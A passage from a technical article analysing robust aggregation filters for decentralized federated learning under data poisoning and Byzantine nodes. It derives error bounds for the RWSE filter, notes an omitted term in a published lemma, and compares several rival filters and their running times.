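The farthest pair is 0 and 10. The total distance from 0 is $0.2 \times (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 10) = 2.36$, and from 10 it is $0.2 \times (10 + 9.8 + 9.4 + 9) = 7.64$. The filter drops 10. The kept weight is now 0.8, which is not greater than $1-\varepsilon$, so the loop ends. The dropped vector's weight isn't greater than $\varepsilon$ either, so it stays out. The output is the mean of the other four, 0.45, off by 0.01. The plain mean of the five vectors is 2.36, off by 1.9.

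The fifth node runs the same filter on the same five vectors and gets the same 0.45. It discards its own gradient without identifying its data as bad.

### Why the error is bounded

The output can be wrong because the filter dropped honest information and because some poison survived. To separate the two effects, let $m$ be the weighted mean of the *original* gradients of the kept nodes:

$$m = \frac{1}{g_e}\sum_{i \in V_e} a_i \nabla f_i.$$

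The distance from $\mu$ to $m$ comes from the dropped nodes alone. Since $\sum_{i\in V_e} a_i\nabla f_i = g_e m$ and the dropped weight is $1 - g_e$,

$$\|\mu - m\| = \Bigl\|\sum_{i \notin V_e} a_i(\nabla f_i - m)\Bigr\| \le (1-g_e)\,\kappa \le 2\varepsilon\kappa.$$

Each term is small because $m$ is an average of original gradients, all of which lie within $\kappa$ of $\nabla f_i$.

The distance from $m$ to the output comes only from poisoned vectors that survived. If every one of them lies within some distance $D$ of the gradient it replaced, then

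$$\|\hat\mu - m\| \le \frac{1}{g_e}\sum_{i \in V_e \cap S_b} a_i\|X_i - \nabla f_i\| \le \frac{\varepsilon D}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The total error is therefore at most $2\varepsilon\kappa + \varepsilon D/(1-2\varepsilon)$. To bound $D$, Mao and colleagues divide the possible runs into three cases, according to what kind of vector the filter drops and what that vector was paired with.

In the easiest case, the filter drops only poisoned vectors, as in the run above. It drops a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, and at most $\varepsilon$ is poisoned, so the dropped and poisoned weights both equal $\varepsilon$. No poison remains, so $D = 0$ and the whole error is at most $\varepsilon\kappa$. If the poisoned weight is less than $\varepsilon$, the loop runs out of poisoned vectors and also drops at least one honest vector, although the filter may restore it.

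Now suppose that the first honest vector removed was one of an honest pair. That pair was the farthest apart of the vectors remaining at the time, and its distance was at most $\kappa$, so all those vectors were within $\kappa$ of one another. A poisoned vector $X_q$ that survives to the end was therefore within $\kappa$ of the honest vector $X_h$ in that pair, which is itself within $\kappa$ of $\nabla f_q$. Hence $D \le 2\kappa$. The published proof gives the same bound by comparing $X_q$ with an honest survivor, but there may be no honest survivor when $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3, a gap that using the honest pair closes.

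The hard case is when the filter drops an honest vector and keeps a poisoned one. If the fifth node in the example had sent 1.1 instead of 10, the filter would have dropped 0 and returned 0.725. Let $X_h$ be the honest vector dropped the first time this happens, and $X_i$ the poisoned one kept. Suppose the filter has dropped only poisoned vectors until then. Just before this drop, all the honest vectors remain, with total weight $W_g \ge 1-\varepsilon$, alongside poisoned vectors with total weight $W_b \le \varepsilon$. Let $d$ be the distance from $X_i$ to the nearest honest vector.

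Compare the two totals. For an honest $z$, $X_h$ is at most $\kappa$ away and $X_i$ is at least $d$ away. For a poisoned $z$, the two distances differ by at most $\|X_h - X_i\|$, and a detour through the honest vector nearest to $X_i$ shows that this is at most $\kappa + d$. So

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_h - s_i &\le W_g(\kappa - d) + W_b(\kappa + d) \\
&= (W_g + W_b)\,\kappa - (W_g - W_b)\,d \\
&\le \kappa - (1-2\varepsilon)\,d.
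\end{aligned}
$$

The filter dropped $X_h$, so $s_h \ge s_i$ and the right-hand side can't be negative. This gives $d \le \kappa/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In words, a poisoned vector can only beat an honest one if it is fairly close to some other honest vector. It follows that

$$\|X_i - X_h\| \le \kappa + d \le \Bigl(1 + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\Bigr)\kappa.$$

This covers every other poisoned survivor as well. Any such $X_q$ was present at the time, and since $X_i$ and $X_h$ were the farthest pair, $X_q$ was no farther from $X_h$ than $X_i$ was. Adding the distance of at most $\kappa$ from $X_h$ to $\nabla f_q$ gives the key lemma:

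$$\|X_q - \nabla f_q\| \le \Bigl(2 + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\Bigr)\kappa.$$

Putting this value of $D$ into the total error gives

$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\| \le c(\varepsilon)\,\kappa, \qquad c(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon(3-4\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

### How large the constant is

The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ enters twice, once from the lemma, where the honest weight may only narrowly exceed the poisoned weight, and once from dividing by the kept weight. When the weights are equal and $\varepsilon p$ is a whole number, the filter keeps a total weight of exactly $1-\varepsilon$. Repeating the calculation with this value gives the smaller constant $\varepsilon + \varepsilon(3-4\varepsilon)/\bigl((1-2\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$, which Mao and colleagues don't state.

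| Contaminated weight $\varepsilon$ | $c(\varepsilon)$ | Constant for equal weights | Lower limit for any filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.98 | 2.23 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 14.8 | 5.07 | 0.4 |

The last column comes from applying the four-hospital argument to a single use of the filter. Suppose that nodes with a total weight of $1-\varepsilon$ send 0 and the rest send a vector $v$ of length $\kappa$. The right answer is $\varepsilon v$ if no node is poisoned, and $-\varepsilon v$ if the nodes sending $v$ are poisoned and their original gradients were $-v$. Any filter receives the same vectors in both cases, so it is off by at least $\varepsilon\kappa$ in one of them.

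The proven constant is about 6 times this limit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 37 times at 0.4. RWSE's actual error accounts for part of this gap. Suppose two honest nodes of weight 0.3 send 0 and 1, and a poisoned node of weight 0.4, whose original gradient was 0, sends 2.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the filter drops 0, then 1, and returns the poisoned value, 2.9. The correct answer is 0.3, so the error is $2.6\kappa$. RWSE's worst-case error at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ therefore lies between $2.6\kappa$ and $14.8\kappa$. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes very loose as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2, so their statement that the method tolerates attacks on up to half of the nodes is correct only in the sense that the error remains finite.

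The published count of averaging rounds lacks a $2\varepsilon$ term because Lemma 6 of the journal version omits it. Lemma 6 extends the bound to RAGD and cites Lemma 5, which has the full expression, but gives only $(3\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2)/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The missing term accounts for the honest vectors that are dropped, and nothing in the proof removes it. Proposition 2 of the conference version, where Mao and colleagues first state the convergence result, has the same omission. Leaving out the term lowers the constant by a third at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, from 0.61 to 0.41, but only from 14.8 to 14 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The later convergence bounds all use the smaller constant, and they need the full $c(\varepsilon)$ to be correct as proved.

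### Why a node shouldn't just use its own gradient

Even without a filter, an unpoisoned node's own gradient is a decent estimate of $\mu$. Every original gradient lies within $\kappa$ of it, so their weighted mean $\mu$ does too. The node's own term adds no error, so the bound improves slightly to $(1-a_{jj})\kappa$.

RWSE's guarantee is better than $\kappa$ only when $c(\varepsilon) < 1$, which by direct calculation means $\varepsilon$ below about 0.146. Using the constant for equal weights raises the threshold to about 0.185. With this constant, in a fully connected network of twenty hospitals, the guarantee is better than a clean hospital's own gradient with up to three poisoned hospitals, but not with four. This comparison is between worst cases; in the run with five nodes, the filter was off by 0.01, while the clean nodes' own gradients were off by between 0.14 and 0.54.

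However, a node cannot determine whether it is clean. If all five nodes in the example used their own gradients, the fifth would step along its gradient of 10. The averaging rounds would then spread that step across the network, and the mean of the models would move by 2.36 times the step size, as it would without filtering. At moderate $\varepsilon$, the guarantee of $c(\varepsilon)\kappa$ is weaker than the one a clean node gets from its own gradient, but it also holds at poisoned nodes, where the local gradient's error is unbounded.

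RWSE also differs in this way from faster filters that use a node's own vector as a reference. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) notes that an honest node that fully trusts its data and computations can drop the gradients least similar to its own and average the rest, in time that grows only linearly with the number of vectors. In the example, a node holding 0 would drop 10 and get 0.45, the same as RWSE. But the fifth node, which holds 10, would drop 0 because it is the farthest vector, and get 2.95. This doesn't matter for Byzantine nodes, because nobody expects them to compute anything useful. It matters for poisoned nodes in RAGD, which doesn't filter the models that nodes exchange and so needs the poisoned nodes to take good steps too.

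### Is the error really linear in ε?

Mao and colleagues present the linear dependence on $\varepsilon$ as an improvement on many methods for robust mean estimation (estimating a mean when someone has corrupted part of the sample), whose error grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the difference would be between 0.01 and 0.1. They suggest that the improvement comes from assuming a bounded $\kappa$. They are right, but this means that the two rates apply to different problems.

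Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain where the square root comes from. Suppose all we know about the clean data is that its standard deviation in any direction is at most $\sigma$. A share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data could then lie about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the rest, because that adds only about $\varepsilon \cdot \sigma^2/\varepsilon = \sigma^2$ to the variance. These points shift the mean by $\varepsilon \cdot \sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. No estimator can detect whether an adversary has deleted or faked such points, so none can guarantee an error below the order of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. The limit is lower for data with lighter tails. It is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ if extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian, and of order $\varepsilon$ if the data is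 exactly Gaussian.

A finite $\kappa$ is the strictest bound on the tail. No honest vector can be farther than $\kappa$ from the others, so a share $\varepsilon$ of them can shift the mean by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$. However, the least typical hospital alone can determine $\kappa$.

Suppose nineteen of twenty hospitals have a gradient of 0 and one has a gradient of length $\kappa$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is then about $0.218\kappa$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ is about $0.049\kappa$ and $\varepsilon\kappa$ is $0.05\kappa$, so the linear rate gains nothing. If half of the hospitals have each gradient instead, $\sigma = 0.5\kappa$, and the two expressions are about $0.11\kappa$ and $0.05\kappa$. The linear rate is therefore a real advantage when the hospitals all differ from one another by about the same amount, but when only a few are unusual, it mostly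 restates the same quantity in terms of $\kappa$ instead of $\sigma$.

It isn't unique to RWSE either. Karimireddy and colleagues measure differences between honest vectors by their mean square, and find that the best possible *squared* error is proportional to the bad fraction, so the error itself is proportional to the square root of that fraction. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, instead use the largest distance between two honest vectors, as RWSE's bound does. They prove that with $f$ bad vectors among $n$, no filter can guarantee an estimate of the honest vectors' mean with an error below $f/(n-f)$ times that distance. A filter called minimum diameter averaging comes within a factor of two of this limit, so its error is also linear in the bad fraction.

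### Where the number of parameters enters

The constant $c(\varepsilon)$ doesn't depend on the number of parameters $n$, and the proof uses only distances and the triangle inequality. When Mao and colleagues write that the error grows with $\sqrt n$, they mean that $\kappa$ does, which is a rule of thumb about data rather than part of the theorem. If two hospitals' gradients differ by up to 0.01 in each coordinate, the distance between them can be as much as $0.01\sqrt n$, or about 0.28 for 785 parameters and 10 for a million. But if they differ in only a few coordinates, adding parameters on which they agree doesn't increase the distance.

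In the conference version, Mao and colleagues contrast this with two earlier filtering methods whose error, by their account, grows in proportion to $n$ itself. RWSE compares less favourably with methods from the statistical literature. For data with unit variance in every direction, two typical samples are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so RWSE's bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same error for most natural ways to extend the median to many dimensions. They treat it as the shortcoming that newer filters overcome, since the error of those filters doesn't grow with the dimension.

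In high dimensions, every honest sample is far from the mean, each in its own direction. Poisoned vectors can lie just as far out but all in the same direction, which shifts the mean substantially without any one of them looking unusual. RWSE evaluates vectors by their pairwise distances, so it can't detect this.

However, the newer filters detect such a pattern from the shape of the whole sample, so they need a large one. To estimate a Gaussian mean with an error of order $\varepsilon$, even the slow benchmark method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ vectors. With 785 parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is tens of thousands, but a hospital with twenty neighbours has about twenty. A bound that holds for any number of vectors is therefore useful here, even though $\kappa$ contains a $\sqrt n$.

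### How long the filter takes

Mao and colleagues give the running time as linear in $n$ and proportional to $p^2$, where $p$ is the number of vectors that enter the filter. The linear dependence on $n$ is clearly right, because the filter only measures distances between vectors and averages them, and each distance takes about $n$ operations.

Whether the running time is quadratic in $p$ depends on the implementation. The published pseudocode computes the distance between every pair of vectors inside the loop. With equal weights the loop runs about $\varepsilon p$ times, so a literal implementation takes time proportional to $\varepsilon p^3 n$. For 1,000 vectors and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it would compute about 81 million distances.

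The distances don't change when the filter drops a vector, though. A sensible implementation computes all 499,500 of them once, sorts the pairs by distance and works down the list, skipping any pair that includes a dropped vector. The two totals in each pass take about $p$ additions each. The running time is then proportional to $p^2 n$. Sorting adds a term of order $p^2\log p$, which is negligible for models with many parameters. So the claim holds for the algorithm but not for the pseudocode as printed. With about twenty neighbours, neither version takes long compared with computing a gradient over thousands of images.

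The total computation across the network is larger, since every node runs its own filter. In a fully connected network, it is about $p^3 n$ operations per gradient step even with the better implementation, although the nodes work in parallel.

### The cost of filtering clean data

RWSE does not check whether there is anything to drop. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the loop always runs, and on clean data everything it drops is honest.

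If the fifth of the same five nodes keeps its gradient at 0.5, the farthest pair is 0 and 1.0, with totals of 0.46 and 0.54. The filter drops 1.0 and returns 0.325, although the right answer is still 0.46. This error of 0.135 is more than ten times the error in the poisoned run, where there was a bad gradient to drop. With nothing poisoned, the error is at most $\varepsilon\kappa$ for equal weights and $2\varepsilon\kappa$ in general, which is well within the guarantee, though plain averaging would have made no error.

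This error doesn't average out over the run. Suppose the five local functions are $\tfrac12(x+b_i)^2$, with $b_i$ equal to the five gradients above. The gradients are then $x + b_i$, so they differ by the same amounts at every $x$. The filter therefore drops the same hospital at each step, and the nodes converge to $-0.325$ instead of $-0.46$. The hospital with $b_i = 1.0$ loses all influence on the final model only because its patients are the least typical.

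Experiments with other filters suggest this can be serious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with twenty workers and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and each worker's data was different. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Krum, which picks the single vector closest to its neighbours, reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. These three filters had largely ignored the rarer digits. When the workers' data was alike, all three were within about one percentage point of plain averaging. A fourth method, which shortens long vectors instead of discarding them, was no less accurate than plain averaging in either setting.

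Karimireddy and colleagues didn't test RWSE, but it should do better than the three filters that failed, because it still averages most of the vectors. Their example makes this plausible. One more worker holds $-1$ than holds $+1$, so the true mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians output $-1$. RWSE drops a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, all of it from the slightly smaller group, and outputs about $-\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. That is $-0.25$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.05$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A larger, more cautious $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a larger error, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ the filter becomes the plain weighted mean and gives no protection.

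A node that knew $\kappa$ could avoid the problem by stopping the loop as soon as the farthest pair is no more than $\kappa$ apart. On clean data the filter would then drop nothing and return the exact weighted mean. The error bound would still hold. If an honest vector remains when the loop stops, any remaining poison is within $2\kappa$ of the gradient it replaced, and the key lemma covers the runs where no honest vector remains. Mao and colleagues don't consider this variant, and it gives up one of the attractions of RWSE, since hospitals that can't see each other's records would have to agree on a value for $\kappa$ in advance. If they set it too high, the filter would keep some poison that the original drops, and if they set it too low, it would again drop honest hospitals.

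## Other ways to compare and combine neighbours' vectors

RWSE uses the distances between pairs of vectors to decide what to drop. Most other robust aggregators compare each vector with a single reference: the ranking of the values in each coordinate, the mean of the neighbourhood, or the vector of the node that runs the filter. Most of them are meant to withstand Byzantine nodes, so nodes filter the models at every exchange instead of filtering only the gradients.

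The earlier run with five nodes shows how the rules differ. The gradients are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and a poisoned 10, each with weight 0.2. The right answer is 0.46, and RWSE returns 0.45.

### Ranking the values in each coordinate

The trimmed mean treats every coordinate separately. A node sorts the $p$ values it has for coordinate $k$, drops the $m$ smallest and the $m$ largest, and averages the rest:

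$$\mathrm{TM}_k = \frac{1}{p-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{p-m} X_{(i),k},$$

where $X_{(i),k}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The node only needs an upper bound $m$ on the number of bad vectors. It drops $2m$ values because the bad ones could be at either end. With $m = 1$ in the example, it drops 0 and 10 and returns 0.6. If it drops everything except the middle value, the rule becomes the coordinate-wise median. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, note that statistical rules like these only work while fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

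The trimmed mean is weak in high dimensions. Suppose 100 honest nodes train 100 parameters, node $i$ holds the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and one poisoned node sends the zero vector. Every coordinate then has a single 1 among 100 zeros, so trimming one value from each end removes the 1 and the output is the zero vector. The honest mean has 0.01 in every coordinate and a length of 0.1, so the error is 0.1. RWSE would drop one honest vector and miss the honest mean by only 0.01. The trimmed mean has a larger error because every honest vector is extreme in one coordinate, and trimming removes that value.

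### Distance from the neighbourhood's mean

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, propose iterative outlier scissor (IOS). A node starts by trusting all the vectors it has, including its own, and then repeats two steps $q$ times:

1. Compute the weighted mean of the trusted vectors.
2. Drop the trusted vector farthest from that mean, but never the node's own.

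The output is the weighted mean of the remaining vectors. IOS adapts an older rule for servers, FABA, which uses the plain mean. At the four clean nodes in the example, both rules compute a mean of 2.36, drop 10 and return 0.45.

For single numbers, these rules are more similar to RWSE than they look. The farthest pair consists of the smallest and largest values. All the other values lie on one side of each end point, so its total weighted distance to them equals the total kept weight times its distance from the weighted mean. Comparing the two totals in RWSE is therefore equivalent to comparing the two end points' distances from the weighted mean. With equal weights and the same number of drops, FABA and RWSE give identical outputs. In more dimensions, they can drop different vectors.

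IOS needs an estimate $q$ of the number of bad neighbours and a doubly stochastic weight matrix. To construct the matrix, nodes usually tell their neighbours how many links they have, and a Byzantine node can lie about this. Wu and colleagues suggest that the nodes first run a separate protocol that maps the network despite such lies. IOS takes about $qpn$ operations, where RWSE takes about $p^2n$, so it needs far fewer when few neighbours are bad.

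RAGD could only use IOS without the exemption for a node's own vector, because a poisoned node would otherwise never drop its own gradient.

### Distance from the node's own vector

A node can also keep every neighbour but limit how far each one pulls. Clipping shortens a vector $z$ to length $\tau$ if it is longer than that:

$$\mathrm{clip}(z,\tau) = z\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\right), \qquad \hat x_j = x_j + \sum_i a_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_i - x_j,\ \tau_j).$$

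In centred clipping, a server measures the differences from its previous output. In clipped gossip, also called self-centred clipping, each node measures them from its current model, as in the formula.

Everything depends on the radius $\tau_j$. With a fixed radius, a Byzantine neighbour keeps its full pull even when all the honest nodes already agree. The theory of clipped gossip instead uses

$$\tau_j^2 = \frac{1}{\delta_j}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} a_{ij}\|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

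where $\delta_j$ is the weight of $j$'s Byzantine neighbours. At the node that holds 0 in the example, this gives a radius of 1.18, and the 10 counts as 1.18. But the node would have to know which neighbours are honest. If it included all of them in the sum, the 10 would raise the radius to 10.07 and escape clipping entirely.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024), each node removes the vectors farthest from its own, farthest first, as long as their total weight stays within a bound $\delta_{\max}$. It then computes the radius from the remaining vectors, clips those, and puts its own vector in place of the removed ones. The node at 0 removes 10 and moves to 0.36, where it would also go if it gave the fifth node's weight to itself. The running time grows linearly with the number of neighbours.

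Replacing the unknown honest set with the survivors weakens the guarantee. The squared error is at most $10\,\delta_{\max}$ times the largest squared distance to an honest neighbour. The bound for clipped gossip is $4\delta_j$ times the weighted sum of those squared distances, but it requires a radius that nodes cannot obtain. A node that ignores all its neighbours is within the largest of those distances from the honest weighted average, so the remove-then-clip bound improves on ignoring them only when $\delta_{\max}$ is below 0.1. Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small $\delta_{\max}$ and raising it until training performs well. That requires a reliable measure of accuracy, which a hospital that sees only its own patients may not have.

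### Disagreement and unequal influence

According to Wu and colleagues, one problem with applying server-based filters to nodes' models without a server is that the nodes may never agree, even if nobody attacks. For example, if six honest nodes in a ring have models 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and each takes the median of its own model and its two neighbours', no model ever changes, because every node has at least one neighbour with the same model. In an experiment with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, where each pair had a link with probability 0.7, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all performed poorly, while IOS had the highest accuracy and little disagreement. IOS can also get stuck on the ring if $q = 1$, but it becomes ordinary averaging at $q = 0$, whereas the median has no such setting.

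The other problem is that some honest nodes may count more than others. Both problems appear in the definition of a $(\rho, M)$-robust aggregator, which Peng and colleagues use to compare filters. Let $M$ be a matrix of non-negative weights over the honest nodes and the links between them, with rows that sum to 1. Here $M_{jv}$ is the weight that node $j$ gives to honest node $v$. Nobody actually averages with these weights, so $M$ is called the virtual mixing matrix. A filter qualifies if, at every honest node $j$ and whatever the bad neighbours send,

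$$\|\hat x_j - \bar x_j\| \le \rho\, \max_{v}\|x_v - \bar x_j\|, \qquad \bar x_j = \sum_{v} M_{jv}\,x_v,$$

where $v$ runs over $j$ and its honest neighbours. The contraction constant $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho$ that describes how fast RAGD's averaging converges) measures how far the output can be from *some* weighted average of honest vectors. $M$ determines which average that is.

As with ordinary averaging, the honest nodes have equal influence in the long run only if the columns of $M$ also sum to 1. The trimmed mean and FABA approximate the plain mean of each neighbourhood, so they don't meet this condition when some nodes have more neighbours than others. Peng and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\beta$, the sum of the absolute differences from equal influence. It is $4/21 \approx 0.19$ for the earlier line of three hospitals if each weights its neighbourhood equally. For a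 long run, their bound on the squared gradient norm, averaged over the iterations, is of order

$$\left(\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\lambda-4\rho)^2} + \beta^2\right)\xi^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average, and $\lambda$ is small if averaging with $M$ quickly brings the models together. The term with $\beta$ remains even if there are no attackers and $\rho = 0$.

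Symmetric weights avoid the imbalance. If every honest node adds its Byzantine neighbours' weights to its self-weight, the honest nodes' matrix stays symmetric and each row still sums to 1, so each column does too. Clipped gossip and remove-then-clip are designed to approximate this average. RWSE also avoids the imbalance because its weights are doubly stochastic by assumption.

### How the constants compare

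Peng and colleagues list the order of $\rho$ for five rules in terms of $\delta$, the largest share of bad vectors in any honest node's neighbourhood. Their convergence theorem requires $\lambda < 1$ and $\rho < (1-\lambda)/4$. In a fully connected network $\lambda = 0$, so $\rho$ must be below 1/4. The last column applies this condition as if the unstated constant factor in each order were 1.

| Rule | Proven constant | Virtual mixing matrix | Tolerated share, fully connected |
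|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | order $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ | rows sum to 1 | 17% |
| FABA | order $\delta/(1-3\delta)$ | rows sum to 1 | 14% |
| Centred clipping | order $\sqrt{\delta}$ | rows sum to 1 | 6% |
| Clipped gossip | order $\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$ | doubly stochastic | 7% |
| IOS | order $\delta/(1-3\delta)$ | doubly stochastic | 14% |
| RWSE | $c(\varepsilon)$, exact, for gradients | doubly stochastic, over all nodes | below 50%, poisoned nodes only |

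The percentages are only a rough guide, since larger constant factors would lower them. For the trimmed mean, the factor must depend on the number of parameters. In the example with 100 parameters, $\delta$ is about 0.01 but the error is 0.1 times the largest honest distance, so the factor is about ten. If the example grows to more parameters, the factor grows like the square root of their number. FABA's limit of one third comes at least partly from the proof, because for single numbers with equal weights FABA coincides with RWSE, whose bound stays finite up to one half.

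The last row bounds a different quantity from the others. $\rho$ multiplies the distance between *models*, which shrinks as the nodes come to agree, while $c(\varepsilon)$ multiplies the distance $\kappa$ between *gradients*, which doesn't shrink when the data differs. If $\rho$ is above the limit, there is no guarantee, whereas RAGD's bound remains finite when $c(\varepsilon)$ is 4 or 15, though it may be too loose to be useful.

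A fairer comparison is with server-based filters that also act on gradients. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) bounds the error of several such filters relative to the root-mean-square distance of the honest vectors from their mean. With 10% bad vectors, the error is at most 0.53 times that distance for a variant of centred clipping, 1.1 times for the trimmed mean, 2.2 times for the geometric median and 3.2 times for Krum. The root-mean-square distance is never more than $0.71\kappa$, so the clipping variant is within $0.38\kappa$ of the honest mean, or $0.48\kappa$ of RWSE's target. RWSE's bound for equal weights is $0.46\kappa$. The two bounds are therefore about equal in the worst case, but the clipping bound is much smaller when only a few honest nodes are unusual.

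### Robust summation and the connectivity of the honest nodes

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, ask how many Byzantine nodes any method that filters models can tolerate on a given network. Gossip is their term for repeated averaging with neighbours. Each honest node applies a filter $F$ to the differences between its own model and its neighbours':

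$$x_i^+ = x_i - \gamma\,F\bigl((w_{ij},\, x_i - x_j)_{j}\bigr).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are symmetric and $\gamma$ is a communication step size. If $F$ is the plain weighted sum and all nodes are honest, this is ordinary averaging, which leaves the mean unchanged. A robust filter applied to the models themselves gives a biased estimate of that mean on a sparse network.

The filter must be a robust summation. Suppose the bad neighbours have a total weight of at most $b$. For any vectors $z_i$ and any set $S$ that excludes at most a weight $b$ of them, a robust summation with constant $k$ satisfies

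$$\Bigl\|F - \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i\Bigr\|^2 \le k\,b \sum_{i\in S} w_i\|z_i\|^2.$$

The error is therefore small when the honest models are close together. Since $S$ is unknown to the node, the inequality has to hold for every candidate.

Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule, the clipped sum, shortens every difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then takes the weighted sum. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest distance such that the neighbours at least that far away have a total weight of at least $2b$. With equal weights and $f$ bad neighbours, it is the $2f$-th largest distance. The published formula also divides by the number of vectors, which must be a mistake, because a robust summation has to return the plain sum when $b = 0$. The clipped sum has $k = 2$. Dropping the farthest neighbours, with total weight $b$, and summing the rest has $k = 4$, as does clipped gossip, whose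 radius cannot be obtained.

Given these constants $k$, one round of filtered gossip brings the honest models closer to their original mean whenever $2kb < \mu_2$, where $\mu_2$ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest nodes. For the clipped sum, this condition is $4b < \mu_2$. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest value of $\sum w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$, summed over the links between honest nodes, when the numbers $v_i$ add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. It is zero if the honest nodes form separate pieces and small if only a few weak links hold them together.

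No algorithm can have a guarantee in terms of $b$ and $\mu_2$ alone unless $2b < \mu_2$. To see why, suppose the honest nodes form two equal groups, each densely connected inside, and every node gives a total weight of $b$ to the other group. One group holds 0 and the other holds 1. A node that holds 0 must allow for the entire other group being Byzantine, since that group's weight is only $b$. In that case the honest nodes already agree exactly, and any move would take them away from their mean. So the node must stay at 0, and by the same argument the nodes in the other group must stay at 1. With $v_i$ positive on one side and negative on the other, the formula gives $\mu_2 = 2b$ for this network.

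In a fully connected network with equal weights, the limit requires fewer than a third of the nodes to be Byzantine, and the clipped sum tolerates up to a fifth. With twenty nodes, no algorithm can guarantee progress against seven Byzantine nodes. The clipped sum has a guarantee against three, and dropping the farthest neighbours has a guarantee against two. As Gaucher and colleagues read it, the proof for IOS requires $8b\sqrt{h} \le \mu_2$ with $h$ honest nodes, so tolerating even one Byzantine node takes at least 64 honest ones. IOS does much better than that in experiments, so the condition reflects the limits of the proof more than those of the rule.

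Sparse networks do far worse. One Byzantine hospital in the ring of twenty leaves the honest ones in a line with $\mu_2 \approx 0.009$, while $b = 1/3$. The impossibility result concerns the whole class of networks with given $b$ and $\mu_2$, so it doesn't prove that every algorithm fails on this particular line. Still, a hospital next to the Byzantine one has only two neighbours and cannot tell which of them is Byzantine.

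### Filtering gradients once or models every time

Even where the condition on connectivity holds, filtering does not remove all of a Byzantine node's influence. The five numbers of the example can be treated as models, with the fifth node now Byzantine and sending 10 in every round. The honest nodes use the clipped sum with $\gamma = 1$. One round takes them from 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 to 0.56, 0.56, 0.6 and 0.76, which brings them much closer together but moves their mean from 0.45 to 0.62. Further rounds bring them into agreement at about 0.67. Without a filter they would all have ended up at 10, so the filter removes most of the bias, but the rest is permanent.

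Running more than one round doesn't help in this example, which lies exactly on the boundary $4b = \mu_2$. The mean squared distance from the original honest mean falls from 0.148 to 0.036 in the first round, then rises to 0.048 as the disagreement vanishes and the bias accumulates. Gaucher and colleagues give a general bound on how far the honest mean can drift. With one Byzantine node among twenty fully connected ones, the bound is 0.46 standard deviations of the honest models for one round and 0.85 for any number of rounds.

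In RAGD, averaging rounds cause no drift because every node averages correctly. A poorly connected network needs more rounds, but the bias comes only from one filtered gradient per step and doesn't depend on how fast the network averages once the models are close. By contrast, Peng and colleagues' error bound for filtered models depends on the network through the factor $\rho/(1-\lambda-4\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.05$, this factor is 0.06 in a fully connected network and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.7$.

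Gaucher and colleagues design an attack in which the Byzantine nodes find the two parts of the honest network that are most weakly connected to each other and push them in opposite directions. In their experiment with handwritten digits, it disrupted more than earlier attacks did the training that used IOS, clipped gossip or the rule that drops the farthest neighbours, while the clipped sum performed well. A poisoned node couldn't carry out this attack, because it sends every neighbour the same correctly averaged model.

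The choice between the two approaches therefore depends mainly on whether nodes can be trusted to run the software. RAGD's exact averaging is useless if they can't. If they can, filtering the models needlessly reduces accuracy and restricts the network, since the attack it guards against won't happen.

### Computing a trimmed mean across the whole network

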